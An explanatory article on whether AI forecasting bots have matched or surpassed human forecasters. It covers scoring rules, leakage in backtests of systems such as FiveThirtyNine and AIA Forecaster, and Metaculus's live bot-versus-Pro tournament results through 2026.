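# Ben Wilson's Metaculus benchmarks and the debate over superhuman AI forecasting

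## What counts as superhuman forecasting, and how forecasts are scored

Judgmental forecasting means putting a probability on a question about the future that will have a definite answer by a set date, such as whether a company will file to go public before March 15 or whether two countries will go to war within the year. People compete at it in tournaments, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the name "superforecasters" for the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. In recent years bots have competed too. These programs use a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Researchers disagree about how close the best bots have come to the best people, and some of that disagreement is about what "superhuman" should mean.

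Two much-quoted predictions about when AI will match top human forecasters come from the podcast Conversations with Tyler. In *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), the host, economist Tyler Cowen, asked the election forecaster Nate Silver when an AI would predict better than Silver does. Silver was unsure that superintelligence would arrive at all, so Cowen asked about a lower standard, an AI as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. Cowen guessed three to four years, maybe two, and Silver said "15 or 20." When they returned to the question in *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), Cowen remembered Silver's figure as "at least 10 to 15 years." Silver thought that was still about right, and Cowen cut his own estimate to one to two years.

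This is why the literature has two versions of Silver's view. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) quoted his estimate as 15 or 20 years in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, which announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, quoted it as 10–15 years. Both numbers are in the transcripts, but Phan and colleagues changed the question. They presented Silver's answer as one about "superhuman forecasting abilities", when Cowen had asked about an AI that only matches a superforecaster. A bot that matched one superforecaster would win the argument for Cowen but still not be superhuman in most senses of the word.

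Silver reasoned that election data are sparse and that forecasters often have to make judgment calls on incomplete information. In 2025 he added that real-world inputs keep changing, unlike those of a Math Olympiad problem, and that language models were very bad at poker. Cowen said superforecasters are "not Einsteins", only disciplined people with good methods, and he suspected that five of them writing a five-page prompt for the next model would be enough.

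Much of the evidence on who was right comes from Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users and scores them once the answers are known. Since July 2024 it has run tournaments in which bots answer some of the same questions as ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus pays and selects for strong track records and clear reasoning. Ben Wilson, an AI research engineer, runs the series, now called FutureEval, according to the Foresight Institute's *Benjamin Wilson*. His colleagues posted the 2024 results, according to the list of posts at Metaculus. Wilson and Bash signed the analysis for the first quarter of 2025, and Wilson has been the main name on the tournament analyses since.

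### Four standards

The lowest standard anyone might call superhuman is beating the public, meaning people with no special record at forecasting. A higher standard is beating a single expert, such as one superforecaster or one Pro, and a higher one still is beating the combined forecast of a group of experts. The highest is beating all of these by a wide margin, as chess programs beat grandmasters, which is probably what most people picture when they hear "superhuman".

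Phan and colleagues used "superhuman" in a weaker sense. They wrote that their bot was "around crowd level in accuracy", and reasoned that since crowds of experienced forecasters usually outperform individuals, a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman. Even if their accuracy figures are right, this shows only that the bot beats the typical individual. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong post about the system, doubted that it would perform as well as advertised on live questions, and that even the advertised performance would count as superhuman. Metaculus replied within weeks that Silver's scepticism was "still warranted", because AI did not yet match experienced forecasters.

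Matching human forecasters is also a different finding from beating them. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described results that fit parity better than outperformance. Those results would satisfy Cowen's wording but not the headline Phan and colleagues had written two years earlier.

### Why a group beats its members

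A crowd's forecast can be more accurate than its average member's. Each person's forecast mixes information with personal error, and errors in different directions cancel. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%, and each forecast is measured by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If it happens, the squared gaps are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while the middle forecast of 70% gets 0.09. If it does not happen, they are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81, which average 0.517, while the middle forecast gets 0.49. In both cases the middle forecast beats the average member by about 0.027.

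One of the three forecasters always does better than the middle forecast, but it is the 90% forecaster if the event happens and the 50% forecaster if it doesn't. Few people are consistently on the right side. For the mean of a group, the advantage over the average member is mathematically guaranteed and equals the variance of the forecasts. For the median, it is only a strong tendency. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, which matters for bots because ten of them may run on similar language models and read the same news.

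Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median of all its forecasters' predictions, with more weight on recent ones. It beats most of those forecasters because, according to Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, it is less noisy, less biased and more often up to date. If it were a person, it would have ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A bot that equalled it would therefore outrank nearly every individual user, but could still lose to a team of Pros.

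Bot against crowd, bot against expert and team against team are therefore three different contests, and a bot can win one while losing another. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared single language models with the median of a group of superforecasters, a reader commented on the institute's post that this was unfair to the models, and that one model should face one superforecaster, or a crowd of models should face a crowd of people. The complaint is fair if the question is Cowen's. It has less force for someone deciding whether to replace a panel of forecasters with a bot, because they would be giving up the panel's median. The result of Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament also depended on the comparison. Metaculus reported that nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot, but the gap between the ten-Pro team and the ten-bot team was not statistically significant.

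### The Brier score and its floor

The Brier score is the squared gap from the example above, averaged over many questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

No forecaster can expect to reach zero, however good, if events are partly a matter of chance. Say an event has a true chance *q* and a forecaster says *p*. The expected score is

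*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the lowest possible expected score, which even someone who knows the true chance cannot beat. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A rule like this, where honesty gives the best expected score, is called a "proper" scoring rule. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, forecasters simply earn the probability they put on the correct outcome. Someone who knew that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would then do better on average by saying 5%.

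If an event has a true chance of 60%, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing about the event and says 50% gets 0.25, only 0.01 worse.

That difference is hard to detect without many questions, because luck has a much larger effect on each score. On any one such question, the perfect forecaster either beats the shrugger by 0.09 or loses by 0.11. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the shrugger would come out ahead about 13% of the time. It would take about 384 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average). Metaculus's comparisons of bots and Pros use about 100. A result of "no significant difference" on that many questions is therefore compatible with equal skill or with a modest, real lead for either side.

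Even a forecaster who knows the true probability can expect a Brier score of 0.25 on a toss-up and about 0.01 on an event with a 99% chance, so scores depend heavily on which questions a forecaster answered. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on one set of questions may be worse than one who scores 0.18 on another. A fair comparison needs the same questions, and preferably forecasts made at the same time, since a later forecast can draw on more news.

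### Head-to-head and peer scores

Metaculus handles this by scoring forecasters relative to one another. Its scores come from the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, which is also a proper rule. For two forecasters, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot's probability for the outcome ÷ Pro's probability for the outcome).

A score of zero means the bot and the Pro did equally well, and a negative score means the bot did worse. Suppose the bot says 60% and the Pro says 75%. If the event happens, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −22. If it doesn't, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about +47. The same 15-point difference has a larger effect in the second case because the Pro gave that outcome a lower probability.

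If the Pro's 75% is the true chance, the bot's expected score is about −5 per question. If the bot made this same 15-point error on 100 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for its average score would run from roughly −11 to +1. Because that interval includes zero, even an error this large and consistent might not be statistically significant.

Logarithmic scoring also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains about one point if the event happens and loses 230 if it does not. In the first Metaculus tournament, one of the site's own simple bots gave 1% to an event that then occurred, on a question where the median bot had said 62%, and it lost 383 points. The Pros had not forecast that question, which is partly why the same bot ranked 40th in the provisional ranking of bots but first in the provisional head-to-head ranking against the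 Pros. Metaculus attributed the discrepancy to noise, which was greater than its staff had expected.

Two of Metaculus's precautions matter for interpreting any later result. First, it proposed giving related questions lower weights, so that three logically linked ones count as one and a half. Such questions carry less information than their number suggests. For example, fifteen questions on which countries will confirm a strain of mpox tend to resolve the same way. The second precaution guards against mistaking luck for skill when choosing the best bots. If 100 fair coins are each tossed five times, about three will land heads every time. Similarly, a large field of mediocre bots will contain a few that seem to beat the Pros. Metaculus therefore chooses its bot team using questions the Pros did not answer, then makes a single comparison on those they did.

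The spot peer score is used to rank a whole field of forecasters. It is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question, taken at one moment, which in these tournaments is when the question closes. If three people forecast 75%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, they score about +31, −2 and −29. The scores on a question always sum to zero, so a peer score depends on who else is forecasting, and a 15 earned against bots is not equivalent to a 15 earned against ordinary Metaculus users.

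### Is there room above the best humans?

The floor in the Brier score also underlies an argument that bots will never be superhuman in the strongest sense. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argue that few real-world tasks limit humans so severely that AI can far surpass them, as it did in chess. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error" that comes from chance, and that human performance is already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

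In terms of the formula, *q*(1 − *q*) is large and the humans' (*p* − *q*)² is already small. People agree that the floor exists but disagree about whether expert teams are anywhere near it. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody observes the true chance of a one-off event.

Daniel Reeves offers some evidence for the pessimists in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He and his co-authors compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models on American sports and film revenues, and the markets were barely better. He thinks most events people care about are chaotic in the same way, and expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting and then stop improving.

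Scott Alexander objects in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that sports leagues deliberately make games even. The markets in the sports data improved on a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13. This is a good reason not to apply the sports result to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that the Pros could do much better, since the Metaculus questions may just be more lopsided. Alexander's own guesses at the ceiling, which he admits are rough, are also modest. When a market of strong human forecasters gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will far surpass the top humans.

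He also says that, of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, this is the one he has thought about longest without finding a decisive refutation. In 2026 he wrote that another year of results should give a good idea of who is right, and that two years should be decisive. If bots keep improving well past the expert teams, the argument from irreducible error fails. A plateau would be harder to interpret, since scores could level off because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be or because the language models have stopped getting better at forecasting.

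## Tests on past questions: Halawi et al. and FiveThirtyNine

The cleanest way to test a forecasting bot is to have it forecast open questions and wait for the answers. That can take months or years, by which time newer language models have usually come out. So most early research used backtests, in which a bot forecasts questions whose answers are already known, as if from an earlier date.

A typical backtest starts with a language model and the date on which its training data reportedly ends. The researchers collect questions that opened after that date and have since resolved. For each forecast, they pick a simulated date between the question's opening and its resolution. The bot searches for news published before the simulated date and gives a probability. The researchers then score that probability against the outcome and compare it with the human crowd's forecast on the simulated date.

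The comparison is fair only if the bot has no access to information from after the simulated date. Researchers call such access leakage, and it is hard to prevent.

### How the future leaks in

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of leakage. Several come from search engines, which let users limit results by date but often get the dates wrong. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page listed as January 14 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October. Publishers also update old articles without changing the date, and sidebars and comments on an old page can contain recent news.

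Search rankings are a subtler problem. They can leak information about later events even when every page is a perfect snapshot, because today's algorithm decides which old pages come first. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it only became world-famous with the pandemic. Similarly, if Israel did attack Iran, old articles that predicted an attack may now rank above those that dismissed the idea, giving a bot that reads the top results a hint that nobody had at the time.

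The language model's training data may also cover the events it is forecasting. Developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about stale answers, and they don't guarantee that the data contains nothing later. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model normally answered as if it had no later information. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They add that newspapers had discussed such a visit in October, so the model may have guessed the date.

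Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher asks a bot to forecast, as if from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can only score the question in 2025 if she has already died. A bot that can tell it is in a backtest can therefore infer that the answer is no without forecasting. Finally, a bot may find the crowd's own forecast in its training data or in a search result and copy it, in which case matching the crowd's accuracy is very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

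Nearly all of these errors help the bot. If a bot loses to people in a backtest, the loss is probably real, whereas a narrow win could be due to leakage.

### A system that came near the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues ran one of the more careful backtests, reported in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They first tested 14 language models without access to news. Most scored about the same as or worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208, while the human crowd scored 0.149.

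They then built a system around GPT-4 to supply what it lacked. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, turns these into search queries, and retrieves articles from news services. A cheaper model rates the articles for relevance and summarizes the best ones. GPT-4 reads the top 15 summaries, lists reasons the event might or might not happen, weighs them, and checks for overconfidence before giving a probability.

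The team also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4, training it further on selected examples. They generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on older questions and looked for those that had beaten the crowd. Selecting winners can teach a model to be overconfident, since a reckless forecast that happens to come true also beats the crowd. So they discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's before training. That left 13,253 examples, of which they used the 6,000 most recent. The final system takes three forecasts from ordinary GPT-4 and three from the fine-tuned copy, and combines them with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of outliers.

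The test set had 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened in June 2023 or later. The team gave each question up to five simulated dates, spaced between its opening and its *scheduled* close. Spacing them up to the actual resolution would have leaked information about the answer. A question like "Will the rocket launch by May?" resolves early only if the rocket launches, so dates that ended well before the scheduled close would have pointed to a yes.

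The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the system's improvement over that baseline was about 70% of the crowd's. The system scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without news or fine-tuning, so most of its advantage over plain GPT-4 came from the news.

Halawi and colleagues wrote that their system "nears the crowd aggregate" and "in some settings surpasses it", but they did not call it superhuman. The company FutureSearch critiqued their paper and three others from 2024 in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. It considered this paper by far the best of the four but its framing misleading, because the team had described a lead of more than 0.02 over guessing as a "large margin" and a deficit of 0.03 as near the crowd. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that superhuman results from simple systems would make much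 of its work obsolete, but the inconsistency it found is real.

The "some settings" were cases in which the system could choose when to forecast. On a separate set of questions used for tuning, it had done best against the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the question had opened recently, and when the search found at least five relevant articles. On test questions where the crowd was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. When all three conditions held, as they did for 22% of the forecasts, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. The team estimated this lead at more than 1.5 standard errors, a little short of the usual significance threshold of about two, and warned that their standard errors were probably too small.

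These wins are weak evidence of skill. All of these scores are close to 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, so neither side did much better than that. The system's lead on uncertain questions had also been far larger on the tuning set, where it scored 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246, and almost all of that lead disappeared on new questions. But a weighted average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

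Paleka and colleagues also found leakage in at least 3.8% of the dataset, where the answer could be inferred because the question had resolved early. One question asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Because the dataset only included questions that had resolved by January 2024, the answer had to be yes. If the system got every such question exactly right for that reason, and the questions were otherwise typical, its average score improved by about 0.007. Correcting for this would widen the gap with the crowd, so the main result, that the system came close but lost, holds up.

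### FiveThirtyNine

Seven months later, Phan and colleagues made a much bigger claim about a much simpler system. FiveThirtyNine was GPT-4o with a search tool and a long prompt, without fine-tuning. They prompted the model to behave like an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting", search for articles, and list and weigh reasons on both sides. They then had it correct for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories and check its answer before finalizing it.

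The team tested FiveThirtyNine on 177 past Metaculus questions and reported an accuracy of 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the crowd. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, so a correct forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. On 177 questions, a lead of 0.7 points is about one question.

The crowd was slightly ahead on Brier score, a more informative measure, with 0.0952 to the bot's 0.0999. The bot did better than the crowd, at 0.0934, only after the team applied Platt scaling to the bot's forecasts.

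Platt scaling is a way of correcting a forecaster who is habitually too cautious or too bold. It converts each probability *p* into log odds, stretches or shifts them, and converts the result back into a new probability *p*′:

ln(*p*′ ÷ (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + *b*.

The numbers *a* and *b* can be estimated from past forecasts whose outcomes are known. When *b* is zero and *a* is greater than 1, every forecast except 50% moves further from 50%. With *a* at √3, a value that some researchers recommend, 60% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 92%. Moving from 80% to 92% improves the average Brier score if such events happen more than about 86% of the time, and worsens it if they happen less often. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so this adjustment often helps.

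Recalibrating a bot is reasonable, but the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated for the comparison. Scaling turned the bot's deficit of 0.0047 into a lead of 0.0018, so the crowd would have needed an improvement of only about 0.002 to get back in front. Recalibration might have provided that, because combined human forecasts are often too cautious as well, but Halawi and colleagues found the crowds in their data well calibrated, which would leave less to gain. FutureSearch suggested checking whether the bot in any such result would still win if the human forecasts got the same post-processing. The sample of 177 questions is also probably too small to separate forecasters this close together.

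Phan and colleagues used "superhuman" in a weak sense, so a tie with the crowd was enough for their headline. They compared this usage to calling image classifiers superhuman on a standard test even though doctored pictures fool them. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. Those models appeared to beat the crowd but still trailed experts by a significant margin.

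Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier paper, then ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. These questions were apparently harder than the first set, but the crowd answered the same ones and did much better. Halawi posted the results of this informal test on social media, and at least one reader wanted someone else to repeat it before trusting it. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could identify Mike Johnson as speaker of the US House, though he became speaker in late October 2023, close to or past the model's supposed knowledge cutoff. One question in the Metaculus data was about this event.

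Other critics criticized the search tool. One example in the announcement was the question of whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A LessWrong user searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with results limited to before October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. Users also found contradictory forecasts. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30% chance of having one before 2040, even though anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

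The authors partly conceded the last point but little else. Their announcement had already acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent and that it did poorly on very recent events. One author said that they had screened out leaks more carefully than critics assumed, and Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, defended the word "superhuman". The system filtered out articles with obvious later information. Paleka and colleagues consider such filters imperfect, partly because they miss some leaks. Removing an article that was later updated can also help the bot, because the original version may have pointed to the wrong answer and could have misled a forecaster at the time. FutureSearch, one of the critics, withdrew a mistaken claim that the team had compared the bot with five random forecasters instead of the crowd.

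Halawi's rerun is the strongest evidence against the claims made for FiveThirtyNine, because it used the same code and the bot lost by a wide margin. Metaculus offered to pay the costs if Hendrycks or anyone else entered a single-prompt bot in its live tournament.

### The AIA Forecaster

The strongest backtest result came a year later, from the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents research a question separately, each choosing its own searches. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them, runs more searches to settle them, and revises the average forecast if it is confident. Finally, the system adjusts the forecast with Platt scaling.

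Alur and colleagues tested the system on questions from ForecastBench and compared it with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, averaging eight per question. That is a much tougher standard than a public crowd. On the first set, of 498 questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110. On the second, of 602, the system scored 0.1099 and the superforecasters 0.1152. Alur and colleagues described the system and the superforecasters as statistically indistinguishable.

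Scaling mattered here too, because without it the system scored between 0.1125 and 0.1140 on the first set, slightly behind the superforecasters. But the team handled the comparison better than the FiveThirtyNine team had. They took their value of *a*, √3, from earlier research instead of fitting it to the test questions, and they also tried scaling the superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters' median scored best with *a* at 1.72, which means it had also been too cautious, but the scaled system still beat it.

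They also measured leakage by having a language model check the search results for information from after the simulated date, then auditing 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked. Removing everything the checker had flagged barely changed the score of a simplified version of the system, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This is somewhat reassuring, but the checker missed nine of the 25 leaks the auditors found in their sample, so the filtered results still contain some leaks.

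Two other results are less favorable to the system. On the 76 questions that came from prediction markets, it scored about 0.075 when its prompt included the market price, close to the superforecasters' 0.074, but 0.085 without the price. On 322 busier markets about politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each, it scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106.

The team also ran a live test in August 2025, where leakage was impossible. By the time they scored it, 64 markets had closed. The system scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, but Alur and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small to distinguish the two scores. The test compared the system with market prices, and no superforecasters took part.

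Metaculus reviewed these claims in May 2026 and did not accept them as proof that any bot had matched a superforecaster. It considered backtests error-prone, and noted that many of the papers admitted to leakage and that nobody had reliably reproduced the results on a large set of live questions. The claims also conflicted with the live rankings at the time, in which top human forecasters were still ahead. Metaculus thought the AIA team had done the best job, and that the results of its small live test tentatively suggested accuracy close to the market's. Metaculus runs live tournaments and so has an interest in the comparison, but the AIA team had already raised the same objection about sample size.

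### What a backtest is good for

A backtest can be sound if its designers are strict. They can leave a gap of several months between a model's stated cutoff and the first question, or use only questions that opened after the model's release. They can have the bot search a fixed archive of old news instead of today's web, and include a question only if they could have confirmed *every* possible answer by the day of the test. They should also give the human forecasts any recalibration they give the bot's.

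Even a leaky backtest can be used to compare two versions of the same bot, as long as both have the same access to leaks. Alur and colleagues found that a single forecast scored 0.1182 on average and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. Both used the same kind of search, so leakage is unlikely to explain the difference. Measuring the value of search is harder, because only the version with search can pick up leaks from the web. Their live test is better evidence of that value. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. In the backtest, removing search raised the score only from 0.1140 to 0.1230. The live markets were about to close and depended heavily on recent news, so a bot's score on one kind of question may be weak evidence of how it would do on another.

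Metaculus recommends strict backtests for developing bots. Several bots whose makers relied on backtests later did well on live questions, as did bots built by hobbyists who never ran one.

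## Live tournaments: Metaculus's bots against professional forecasters

In a live tournament nobody knows the answers when the bots forecast, so the leaks that spoil backtests cannot occur. Metaculus has published six live comparisons of a bot team with a Pro team. The Pros scored higher in all six, but their lead in the two from 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck.

### How the tournaments work

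Metaculus writes several hundred questions for each tournament, all due to resolve within a few months. In 2024, it said it favored questions that weren't being asked elsewhere, to reward independent reasoning. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, which Metaculus had chosen mostly at random.

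Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots worked separately and had to answer in the last hour and a half of those three days, without access to the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average of the probability distributions for numeric ones.

Bots qualify for the team by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the shared questions cannot get a bot selected. In spring 2026, for example, a bot called cassi ranked fourth on the shared questions, which would have earned it a place if those questions had counted, but it missed the team because of its results on the others. Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, compared this procedure to a qualification tournament and noted that the Pros also earned their places on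 earlier questions.

Nobody could have assembled the bot team in January, because the qualifying questions ran alongside the shared ones. The comparison therefore measures the season's best bots, and a team picked in advance would probably have done worse.

The team has not always had ten members. The 2024 rules allowed a smaller team if it did better on the qualifying questions, and in the last quarter of that year the team was a single bot.

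### Six comparisons

Wilson's colleagues wrote the 2024 reports, Wilson and Bash wrote the one for early 2025, and Wilson wrote the later ones. The most recent, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), was published on December 1. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but its series of scores includes no comparison with professional forecasters for that season.

| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the outcome, as a share of the Pros' |
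|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) | 99.7% |

The last column converts the scores into probabilities. A head-to-head score is 100 times the log of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, as a geometric average over the questions. If the Pros gave that outcome 50%, the bots would typically have given it 41%. At a score of −1.25, they would have given it a little over 49%.

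The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is too large to be noise. The first four scores average about −14.5, and the spring 2026 score is better by about 13 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. The standard deviation of the bots' scores on individual questions also fell, from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026, so the two teams' forecasts had probably moved much closer together.

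The two 2026 reports use different kinds of p-value. The spring report's 0.247 is one-sided, meaning it is the probability of a Pro lead at least as large as the one observed if the teams were equally good. The summer report's 0.935 is two-sided, so it counts leads that large for either team. The two-sided figure for spring would be about 0.49, so the evidence of a Pro lead weakened less than a direct comparison of the reported values would suggest.

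The teams may differ despite a high p-value, and the summer result is less precise than the spring result. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. A real Pro lead of six points would be compatible with the summer data but not with the spring data. Pooling the two seasons gives a score of about −1, with an interval from about −4 to 2. The Pros may still have a small edge, but an edge as large as in 2025 is very unlikely. Wilson found no significant change between spring and summer (p = 0.784).

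In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, yet nearly tied them on average because many of the bots' wins were larger. A split that lopsided would be rare if each team had an even chance of winning each question, but it doesn't by itself show that the Pros were better, because overconfidence can also produce frequent small wins. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The second will score higher nine times out of ten but do worse on average, because the loss in the tenth case is larger than the nine small gains combined.

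### Single bots against single Pros

Individual bots have performed worse than the bot team. In both 2025 comparisons, all ten Pros ranked above every bot. In spring 2026, nine Pros did, and the tenth finished behind two bots. By summer, only four Pros beat every bot, though Pros still held six of the top ten places.

Nine Pros individually beat every bot, but the Pro team barely beat the bot team. One likely reason is that the Pros see each other's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already reflects some of what the group knows and combining them adds less. The bots had more to gain from combining their forecasts. In spring, the top qualifying bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 in Metaculus's test of different team sizes.

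The ranking also depends on how many questions each forecaster answered, because Metaculus ranks by total points. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but its average score of 23.2 would have put it fifth, ahead of six Pros. It may have been lucky, since its confidence interval ran from 11 to 35. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because in a field of more than 180 forecasters a few are bound to rank too high or too low by chance.

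### Why the gap closed

The changing mix of question types explains very little of the bots' improvement. Metaculus introduced multiple-choice and numeric questions in early 2025, and the bots were especially bad at multiple choice, scoring −37.5, against −9.8 on yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice questions then fell from 17 of 93 in the second quarter of 2025 to 9 of 99 in spring 2026. But if the bots had kept their 2025 score on each type of question and faced the 2026 mix, they would have scored about −18.7 instead of −20. On yes-or-no questions alone, they improved from −14.8 to −2.5.

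The bots' best results in spring 2026 were on numeric questions, where they scored 3.5 points above the Pros. Some of that lead may come from the format, because bots submit a whole probability distribution as data, while people have to shape theirs on a screen. Some bot makers exploited this by putting all their probability on whole numbers when only whole numbers were possible. Metaculus converted such questions to a fairer format when it noticed the problem. There were only 27 numeric questions, so the lead could also be due to chance.

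The number of entrants also grew, from 45 bots in early 2025 to 96, then 173, and finally 274 in summer 2026. The ten best of 274 should be better than the ten best of 45 even if the typical bot is no better, but the typical bot improved too. In summer 2026, Wilson also scored a team of all 274 bots, and it got −12.08. That is no worse than the ten best bots scored a year earlier, although the questions were different.

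That leaves better language models and better scaffolding. To compare models, Metaculus runs its own simple Metac Bots. Each bot searches the news once, puts the results into a standard prompt of about 30 lines, forecasts five times and combines the answers. Since the bots share a prompt, differences between them should mostly reflect the model.

For the first year, the model seemed to matter most. A Metac Bot using OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament in early 2025, ahead of far more elaborate entries, and one using o3 came second of 96 in the next tournament. Metaculus noted that most competitors had avoided these models because of their cost. It concluded that scaffolding helped only slightly. There were exceptions even then. In the tournament that the o1 bot won, a hobbyist's heavily scaffolded bot came eighth using only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, while the Metac Bot with GPT-4o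 came 44th of 45.

That GPT-4o bot's rankings are also the best available evidence on whether the field was improving. It ranked 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Over the same four tournaments, the gap between the bot team and the Pros did not narrow. If the bot stayed the same, its competitors must have improved, and the Pros must have either improved too or benefited from the new question types. Pros told Metaculus that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had.

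The evidence is weaker than those rankings suggest. Metaculus changed the bot's news source after the first tournament and adjusted its prompt after the second, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o in the same period. Ranks also shift when new competitors join late, because they start with zero points in the middle of the leaderboard. A Metac Bot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much less consistent ranks of 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th. GPT-4o may also have become a worse forecaster in absolute terms as its knowledge of the world went out of date.

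Newer models alone do not seem to explain the jump in 2026. In the spring tournament, the best Metac Bot used GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 points against the other Metac Bots. The one with o3, by then about a year old, averaged 8.5. Upgrading the model within the same simple bot therefore added about three points, though the margins of error are wide. The bot team had improved by much more than three points.

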